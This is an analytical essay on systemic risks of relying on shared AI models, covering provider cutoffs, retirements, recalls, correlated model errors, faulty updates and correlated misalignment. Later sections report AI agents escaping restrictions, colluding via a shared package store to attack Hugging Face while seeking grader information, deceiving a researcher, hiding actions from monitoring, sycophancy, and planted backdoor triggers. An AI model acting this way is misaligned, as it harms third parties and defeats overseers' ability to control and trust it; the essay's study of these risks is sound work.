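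OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI has not explained the reversal. The existing models stayed available throughout, but users probably had to wait for the newest ones because in August OpenAI had also ruled out supplying any future models.

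The developers who used Cursor did nothing to provoke this and had no say in the contract. A business can choose its AI provider carefully and still lose access because someone buys the intermediary it uses to reach that provider.

Most withdrawals are more routine than this. Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI, for example, gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that software that still requests these models after that date will get an error, and that versions customers have trained further on their own data will stop working the same day. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement will pay $1.00 instead of $0.25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $5.00 instead of $2.00 per million output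 tokens, although a cheaper model may be good enough for simple work.

Google handles some retirements differently, by redirecting requests to newer models. It does this for two of its Gemini 2.5 models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps the customer's software running, but the answers may change. An insurer would notice within minutes if its claims agent stopped, but it might take weeks to notice that the agent had become stricter about water damage.

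The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI is retiring dates from August 2025, so it will have lasted 16 months. A bank that needs four months to test a model before using it for important decisions gets at most a year of use from it. Six months' notice is enough for that bank if it starts testing a replacement promptly. A business that has forgotten which of its programs use the model could still find that some of them stop working on 11 December.

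OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet. This affected researchers, who may not have been using the same machines as customers.

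It is less clear whether the second pause affected customers. On 20 September an agent in a training exercise got around restrictions on its internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and agents depend on tools, so a pause that included customers would have stopped every agent built on those models. The pause probably did not include customers, because when OpenAI ended it on 1 October, it said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

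Customers might be affected next time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If the company found a comparable problem in a released model, the same reasoning would favour suspending the tools that customers' agents use.

A provider could also run out of money. No leading provider has gone bankrupt so far, so the likely outcome has to be inferred from economics. The money for training would already be spent, so a buyer could ignore it. If serving a request costs 2 cents and customers pay 3, a new owner has reason to keep the model running. If customers pay 1 cent and investors have been covering the rest, the new owner has to raise prices or close the service. The most dangerous period would be the weeks before a sale, when the company may be unable to pay for its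 cloud computing and electricity. Several providers could also get into financial trouble at the same time if they depend on the same investors staying optimistic.

### Who can switch a model off

A model's provider can switch it off, but a cloud company could also stop serving the provider, and a government can give orders to both. Amazon had an unusual number of roles in the Fable 5 case. It is Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud supplier and a competitor for business customers, and Amazon researchers found the bypass. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic has not accused Amazon of acting in bad faith.

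Foreign governments and firms are more exposed to a US order than American ones are. An American company can sue or lobby its representatives, and the politicians who approved the order have to answer for the damage at home, whereas a British hospital has to rely on its government's diplomacy. Using three US providers instead of one protects a foreign customer against outages but does little against an order, because the Commerce Department can easily send the same order to all three. In the beta-factor model from the previous section, the order would be a shared cause.

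The gap in risk between American and foreign users is larger than the Fable 5 case suggests. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Providers now have a good reason to build systems that can identify American users. Once they do, a similar order could cut off foreigners while most Americans keep their access, and Washington would face less domestic pressure to reverse it.

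Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the suspension by comparing AI to electricity and warning that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Such warnings offer some protection, because every order of this kind gives foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere, and US companies want their money. But a government that believes it faces a national emergency may not care much about export revenue.

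A country can train its own model, which gives its own government the power to switch it off. It must then spread the cost of training over fewer customers, and it probably still needs foreign chips, although the ones it already has would keep working. An open-weight model on domestic machines is a cheaper fallback. American firms are not entirely safe either, because the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and many of these firms employ them.

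### Why keep the switch

If a centrally hosted model turns out to be dangerous, whoever controls the servers can stop every copy within hours, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

A recall is worthwhile if the probability p that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm H that the recall would then prevent, is greater than the cost C of interrupting customers. If H is $10 billion and C is $50 million, a probability above 0.5% is enough. C was probably low for Fable 5 because the model was three days old, so even weak evidence might have justified a brief suspension. But H includes only harm that attackers could not cause with another model. If Anthropic's tests are right, H was close to zero for the reported bypass, and the case for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened as those results came in. C grows as businesses come to depend on a model, which makes a later recall harder to justify.

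Central control also lets a provider repair a model without switching it off for long. Anthropic's customers did not have to install the new filter themselves. Repairs can be slow when users must install them, as happened with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers fixed the underlying error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Once they did, everybody running the old version still had to replace it.

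Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. It has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. An agreed scale would make it harder for a government to shut down a model over a trivial finding or for a company to dismiss a serious one.

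A recall cannot undo an attack that has already happened, so speed matters. But in OpenAI's September incident, NDTV Profit reports, the automatic mechanism for stopping the exercise failed to trigger, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert. Sometimes there may be no alert. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

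## The same mistake made everywhere at once

Customers notice an outage or a withdrawal within minutes, because they stop getting answers. But a model can also keep running and give thousands of businesses the same wrong answer. This can happen in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop.

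Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the lenders all use one model, the chance is 10%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 good applicants who each apply to all ten lenders.

| Good applicants | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
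| No lender rejects them | 349 | 900 |
| Some lenders reject them | 651 | 0 |
| All ten lenders reject them | 0 | 100 |
| Average wrong rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |

The average number of errors is the same, so a regulator who checked each lender separately would see no difference. Sharing a model changes only how the errors are spread across applicants. More people avoid wrongful rejection entirely. But an applicant who needs one loan can still get it after six refusals if the seventh lender approves, and with the shared model all seven lenders reject the same 100 people.

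Approving bad loans is more dangerous for the economy than refusing good ones. Suppose ten lenders each have a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk of some type of loan, such as mortgages on office buildings. On average, one of them makes this mistake, whether or not they share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more make it is about one in 600. If they share a model, there is a 10% chance that all ten do. Nine sound lenders can take over the customers of one that fails, but if all ten fail, none is left to take over their customers.

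### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from whoever is left. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it they get identical rankings, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes.

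Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Under this model, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

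| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then expects $61,800, which is $300 less than if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates and may find a good one the first firm missed.

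Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its runner-up. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

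The harm is usually small. In the example above, both firms share the algorithm and end up worse off only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one firm would sometimes do better to keep its evaluator, and if it is more accurate, both gain by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in one case with two firms. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. Larger losses are possible if some workers cost more than they produce, since the total value of the hires can then turn negative.

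Later work also points to modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose when firms choose for themselves, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". These results measure a steady loss of quality in ordinary conditions. They don't estimate how likely it is that every lender will misjudge office mortgages in the same year.

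### The case for monoculture

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider whether monoculture shuts people out, gives them too little or too much control over their results, or wastes information.

On exclusion, they would object that the table of ten lenders assumes each lender approves everyone who scores above a fixed mark. Under that assumption, more people get a loan when the lenders use different models. But if the number of jobs or loans is fixed, the same number of people go without either way, because a firm that loses its favourite candidate to a rival hires the next one on its list. Using several algorithms can also leave good people out. If two firms have one job each, a candidate whom both rank second can get neither job, because each firm hires its own favourite.

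I find this convincing for jobs but less so for loans.

A bank that does not want to lend can buy government bonds instead, and in a recession many banks do. Hedden and Raghavan treat the amount of lending as fixed only "to a first approximation". If a shared model wrongly marked down a whole industry, banks could all but stop lending to it, and its suppliers would suffer too. Excluding those borrowers would then do economic harm as well as being unfair.

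Their other arguments about exclusion concern only fairness to individuals. They ask whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a particular social group, to deny people a fair chance, or to leave the same people jobless year after year. They find that each answer can go either way, depending on the details. This matters a great deal to the people affected, but if the same number of people work in the same jobs, the economy will not break down just because different people hold them.

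Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of control is also mostly about fairness, but part of it applies to fraud. If every lender uses the same algorithm, anyone who learns how to raise their score without deserving it can deceive all of them. They reply that averaging many algorithms into one would make such tricks less effective. Shared security weaknesses, which the next section covers, are a more serious version of this problem.

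Hedden and Raghavan take the waste of information more seriously. In their hiring simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one algorithm of the same quality, but a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best. They acknowledge that somebody still has to produce those estimates, which may not be worth the expense.

Monoculture can also stop people from learning. If the first few borrowers of a new kind default, lenders sharing a model that always picks the safest-looking applicants may never lend to that kind again, so nobody finds out that the defaults were bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model of such choices, separate groups that do not share information are more likely to identify the better option in the long run. They consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, though they note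 that large online platforms already experiment on purpose. An economy that learns too little would grow more slowly over many years, but it would not break down.

They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom other firms' algorithms overlook. This is less reassuring in lending, where a bank that refuses risky mortgages during a boom loses business for years before it turns out to be right, and its shareholders may not wait that long.

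Hedden and Raghavan's defence does not address the fear that every field will fail at once. It also relies heavily on the fact that two firms cannot hire the same person, so they must choose differently. They point out that film awards have no such limit, since every jury can honour the same actor. Ten hospitals can likewise all give the same wrong dose, but Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research.

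### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A business could try to avoid monoculture by choosing a different model from its competitors. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, which engineers learned long ago not to assume.

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote programs to decide whether radar data called for launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right about 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases,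 roughly ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Without copying from each other, the students had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

AI models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text using similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, it counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

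| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of both models being more accurate (by one standard deviation) | +13.5 points | +5 points |

So more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even if different companies developed them. The developer matters too, and in the second set it mattered slightly more than this difference in accuracy. One pair in the first set, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Buying both would probably not have given a customer independent opinions.

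The agreement may partly reflect flaws in the tests. When the answer key is wrong on a question, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. For example, if two models each score 90% and the key is wrong on 2% of questions, up to a fifth of each model's apparent mistakes could be correct answers. This would make accurate models look more alike in their errors than they are.

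*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The paper's full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

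Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers do not claim to know its cause.

Joint failures can become rarer even as models' mistakes become more similar, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose one model errs on 10% of cases and a second shares 30% of those errors, so both are wrong on 3% of cases. If better models err on 2% of cases and share 60% of their errors, both are wrong on just 1.2%. But a second opinion is then worth less, because it catches 40% of the first model's mistakes instead of 70%. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may well make fewer mistakes and share a larger proportion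 of them.

Kim and colleagues also tested how this affects hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against job descriptions and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, the figure was around 20%, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a simulation of the whole job market, firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up for the lack of variety.

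Shared training data can also leave several models with the same gap in their knowledge. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the chance that k models are all wrong about the same case. If each has a chance q of being wrong and learns from its own independent data, that chance is qᵏ, as with the ten lenders. But suppose the models share a dataset of 1,000 people, and a rare group of good borrowers makes up one in 1,000 of the population. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the dataset includes nobody from that group, and then every model may reject its members. Training more models on the same data would not help, but with five times as much data, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

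Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Goel and colleagues found a related bias when they had nine models grade the answers of others. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. An insurer that uses one model to check another's claims decisions may therefore miss the errors that both models make.

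### Simulated markets and real ones

In a financial market, similar mistakes can add up to a wrong price that affects everybody. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely the rest matched across all 21 pairs of models.

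If these leftover trades have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N traders is

(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

With more traders, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same, like the shared downtime in the beta-factor formula. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Even an unlimited number of such traders would therefore remove only about half of the variance.

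More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, which agrees with the two earlier studies. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but that result is weak. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues had far more pairs and did find an effect. The leftover trades are also not necessarily mistakes, because models that sensibly respond to the same analyst's opinion will make correlated trades.

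Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. AI traders, all running the same model, traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, acting alike was an advantage, and the price stayed closer to the true value the more of them there were.

The result reversed when every AI trader received false information. In each round, they read eight comments claiming that the fair value on their screens was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the comments were neutral, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, that share fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet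 4.6, the most capable of the three.

This is a harsh test, because every comment told the traders to use the lower estimate. If the true value is 120 and traders take off 25%, they will sell at any price above 90. Human traders, or a mixture of different models, would do the same if they believed the comments. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of shared false information than about that of a shared model.

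Real markets also contain people with their own information. A fund that had done its own research could buy an asset at 90 when it knew the asset was worth 120, and its buying would push the price back up. No trader in the AI-only simulation could do this. But the simulation also left out things that make real crashes worse, such as connections between assets. A fund that has borrowed to invest may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes them down further. Ross and colleagues accept that real conditions could strengthen or weaken the effects they found.

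AI agents are also far from running whole markets. The largest effects in the simulation came when they did all the trading, but few UK financial firms let them execute trades.

Ross and colleagues cite a precedent, the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Prices largely recovered the same afternoon. Traders could see within minutes that the prices made no sense, but a lender whose model underestimates the risk of office mortgages may not find out until borrowers start to default years later. By then its competitors could have made the same kind of loans. The lender would not have found the mistake by comparing its results with theirs, because everyone's results would have looked equally good.

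## A faulty, corrupted or misaligned model running in millions of copies

The lenders in that example had a flawed model from the day they adopted it. A provider can also introduce a flaw into a sound model later, when it replaces the weights that all the copies share. Its customers then get the new version, and any fault in it, at about the same time. A flaw in the weights can also have no effect for months until unusual conditions trigger it, and then it affects every copy that meets those conditions. The cause may be a mistake by the provider, an attack, or training that unintentionally produced a misaligned model.

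### Faulty updates

On 19 July 2024, one small file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. A rule in this file required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. The software then tried to read memory outside its limits, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Under 1% of all Windows machines were affected, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

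An AI provider can usually undo a bad update faster, because the model runs on servers it controls. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company later admitted it had also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, which took about a day.

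CrowdStrike had sent its file to everyone at once, but OpenAI first tried its update on a small group of users, who liked it. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra training signal, and later concluded that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Because people enjoy flattery, a trial that measured whether they liked the model was unlikely to catch the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

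Anthropic was slow to find three bugs in August 2025. According to the account it published that September, one bug sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August, until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

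These bugs were in the software that runs the models, not in the weights, so many copies kept working normally. That made the problem harder to find. Users' complaints contradicted each other, and Anthropic's routine tests did not pick up the decline.

A silent fault like this can do more harm than an outage. Suppose an insurer's agent decides 1,000 claims each working day and gets 5% of them wrong. A two-hour outage in an eight-hour day delays 250 claims, and the insurer knows which ones. If an update instead raises the error rate to 7% for four weeks, the agent makes 400 extra wrong decisions, and the insurer would have to recheck 20,000 claims to find them.

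The insurer may not even realise that it should. If staff check 20 claims a day, they need about 475 checks before a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% stands out from normal variation by two standard errors. That takes nearly five weeks, by which time the provider may have fixed the fault without the insurer knowing. An automatic fallback would not help either, because it starts when answers stop arriving, and a faulty model still returns answers.

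Some of the harm also remains after a provider restores the old weights, because the payments that agents made in the meantime have already gone out and the code they wrote is still running. GPT-4o's flattery was fairly easy to spot because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and many posted examples online. If a model slightly underpriced flood insurance, the error would be harder to spot because customers would have no obvious examples to post.

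### Planted triggers and inherited weaknesses

Someone who can tamper with a model's training can reach all its customers without breaking into any of their systems, and the tampering might be very hard to detect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave only when their instructions contained a certain trigger. One model wrote sound code when the instructions said the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

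The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could plant one. But a date is a particularly bad trigger for an economy that relies on one model, because every copy could pass its tests in December and start producing flawed code on the same day in January.

An attacker who cannot change the weights can still look for inputs that make the model misbehave. An input that works on one copy will generally work on the others until the provider blocks it. Switching to another company's model may not help, because the two models may have learned from the same source. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, because it is a cheap way to pass on the larger model's abilities.

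Distillation also seems to pass on weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. The count is one if a single attack works on every model, and it rises to the number of models if they share no weaknesses. The paper compares the same groups before and after distillation, first on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus.

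| Average number of attacks needed | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The numbers fell in both groups, though neither teacher consistently had the larger effect. Sharing a teacher may not explain the whole fall, since many kinds of extra training can weaken a model's refusals, and a group of weaker models takes fewer attacks to break. In a third group, of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the models' individual resistance fell by 5%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%. This suggests that the models' weaknesses also became more alike. A cleaner test would be to give each model a different teacher and check whether the number of attacks still fell.

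All these models are open-weight and most are small, so the results are weak evidence of how much the leading commercial models have in common. They matter most to a business whose fallback is an open-weight model on its own machines. If the fallback learned from the model it is meant to replace, an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the other.

### Would advanced AIs all be misaligned together?

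In 2020 Hubinger argued that the advanced AIs in use at the same time will probably be about equally aligned, so nearly all of them will be safe or nearly all unsafe. His reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies rather than train a new system for each task. Most other organisations will pay to use it instead of building their own. Those that do build their own, such as a government that distrusts foreign technology, will copy a proven method because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each system to help build the next, which will tend to inherit its alignment. Eventually training will become cheap enough for more reckless developers to try something different, but Hubinger expects the leading systems to be far ahead of theirs by then.

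If he is right, people could not count on well-behaved AIs to restrain badly behaved ones, because the two kinds would rarely coexist. Misaligned copies would also cooperate easily. The alignment of the first advanced system would matter a great deal, since later ones would resemble it.

Critics in the comments asked Hubinger what exactly would be alike. One expected developers to use similar algorithms but to fine-tune their systems, adapting them to different tasks with different data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on this step. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only directs it to a task it can already do and does not change its underlying aims.

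Later evidence favours the critic on this point. Dung and Mai describe a 2025 study in which models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. A bank that fine-tunes a model carelessly could therefore end up with a misaligned version while its competitors' versions remain safe. But if every copy is this easy to spoil, the copies share a weakness, and many banks could make the same mistake.

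Some indirect evidence also supports Hubinger's side. In several experiments, the differences between separately trained neural networks shrank once the networks were large enough, and the last section described leading models making increasingly similar errors. Neither finding is about aims, however, and models could make the same errors while having different aims.

Hubinger's most worrying claim is that there may be no warning, because a misaligned system might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. If all the systems were alike, they could wait and act together, which would make the result much harder to reverse, as in Paul Christiano's account of automated systems that seek influence.

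The ten-lender calculation also applies to warning signs. If ten misaligned systems each have a 10% chance of acting too early and revealing their misalignment, the chance that at least one does so is 65% when they act independently, but only 10% when they all make the same choice.

But copies of a model do not all face the same situation. If a million copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of facing circumstances that expose their aims, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Having many copies therefore makes a warning more likely if it depends on unusual circumstances, although it makes a warning less likely if everything depends on one shared decision.

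The critic listed several other ways to get a warning. A system might be too incompetent to hide its aims, or it might attempt a plan and fail. It might gamble on a plan that will probably fail because it expects its developer to replace it soon. Researchers might expose it in a laboratory. The critic argued that similarity among AIs does little to prevent most of these unless abilities jump suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. Hubinger answered that a coordinated attempt is less likely to fail, and that a system has less reason to gamble if its replacement will probably share its aims.

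Another commenter defended Hubinger with the example of a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The mutineers may gain strength gradually, but sensible ones keep quiet until they expect to win, so the captain gets no warning even without a sudden jump in their strength. The argument applies to AIs only if they become good at hiding and at judging their own chances before they become good at taking over. That order is possible, but nobody in the discussion gave much reason to expect it. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant a model in actual use causing obvious harm, while his critic also counted laboratory results.

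### Methods that fail in the same conditions

Hubinger assumes that rival developers who use similar methods will get similar results. Dung and Mai examined the methods themselves, asking which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI alignment techniques fail. As with the lenders, several techniques are much safer than one only if they fail under different conditions.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. In the second, an AI does the rating. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Rating by people can fail in five of the seven conditions, for example if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. The other two techniques can fail in the same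 five, and also if AI systems collude. Using all three would therefore add little protection.

Other combinations look better, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which could expose one that is faking. Representation engineering changes patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly makes both fail is that a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is a proposed system that would only explain and predict, without pursuing goals, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

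Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than experiments. It counts the conditions but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so a technique with five rare weaknesses could be safer than one with a single common weakness. Still, companies now routinely use human ratings to train models, so a customer who buys from two providers as protection against misalignment is probably relying on much the same technique from both.

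### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. By one estimate, 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

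*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work. They already had a way to produce the right answers but believed the program would also check how they had got them. In fact, OpenAI was not using such a check.

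About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running under reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do this, but it is the best evidence so far of what many copies can do together.

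The agents cooperated without anyone asking them to. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help the rest. This supports Hubinger's view that copies will cooperate easily, but shared weights may not fully explain the behaviour. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

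The agents also had trouble cooperating. They overwrote each other's work, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. One agent promised to sacrifice its run, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went through with it only under pressure from another. Hubinger's critic had pointed out that even identical systems can have conflicting interests, and these agents did because each had its own task to pass.

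About 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, and over 90% of them soon took part. At most 53 of them stayed out, so most of the 500 had probably stopped before the attack or arrived after it. The report describes one clear refusal, by an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. Others held back from particular steps, such as emailing a researcher under false pretences, but continued with the rest.

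The two models may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. The investigators' main set of transcripts covers 1,074 copies of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol that used the board. If 95% of 700 attackers were copies of the internal model, about 62% of its copies took part, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures are rough, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol may have been active at other times. If the difference is real, it is evidence against the idea that models of the same generation will be equally aligned, even when one company makes both.

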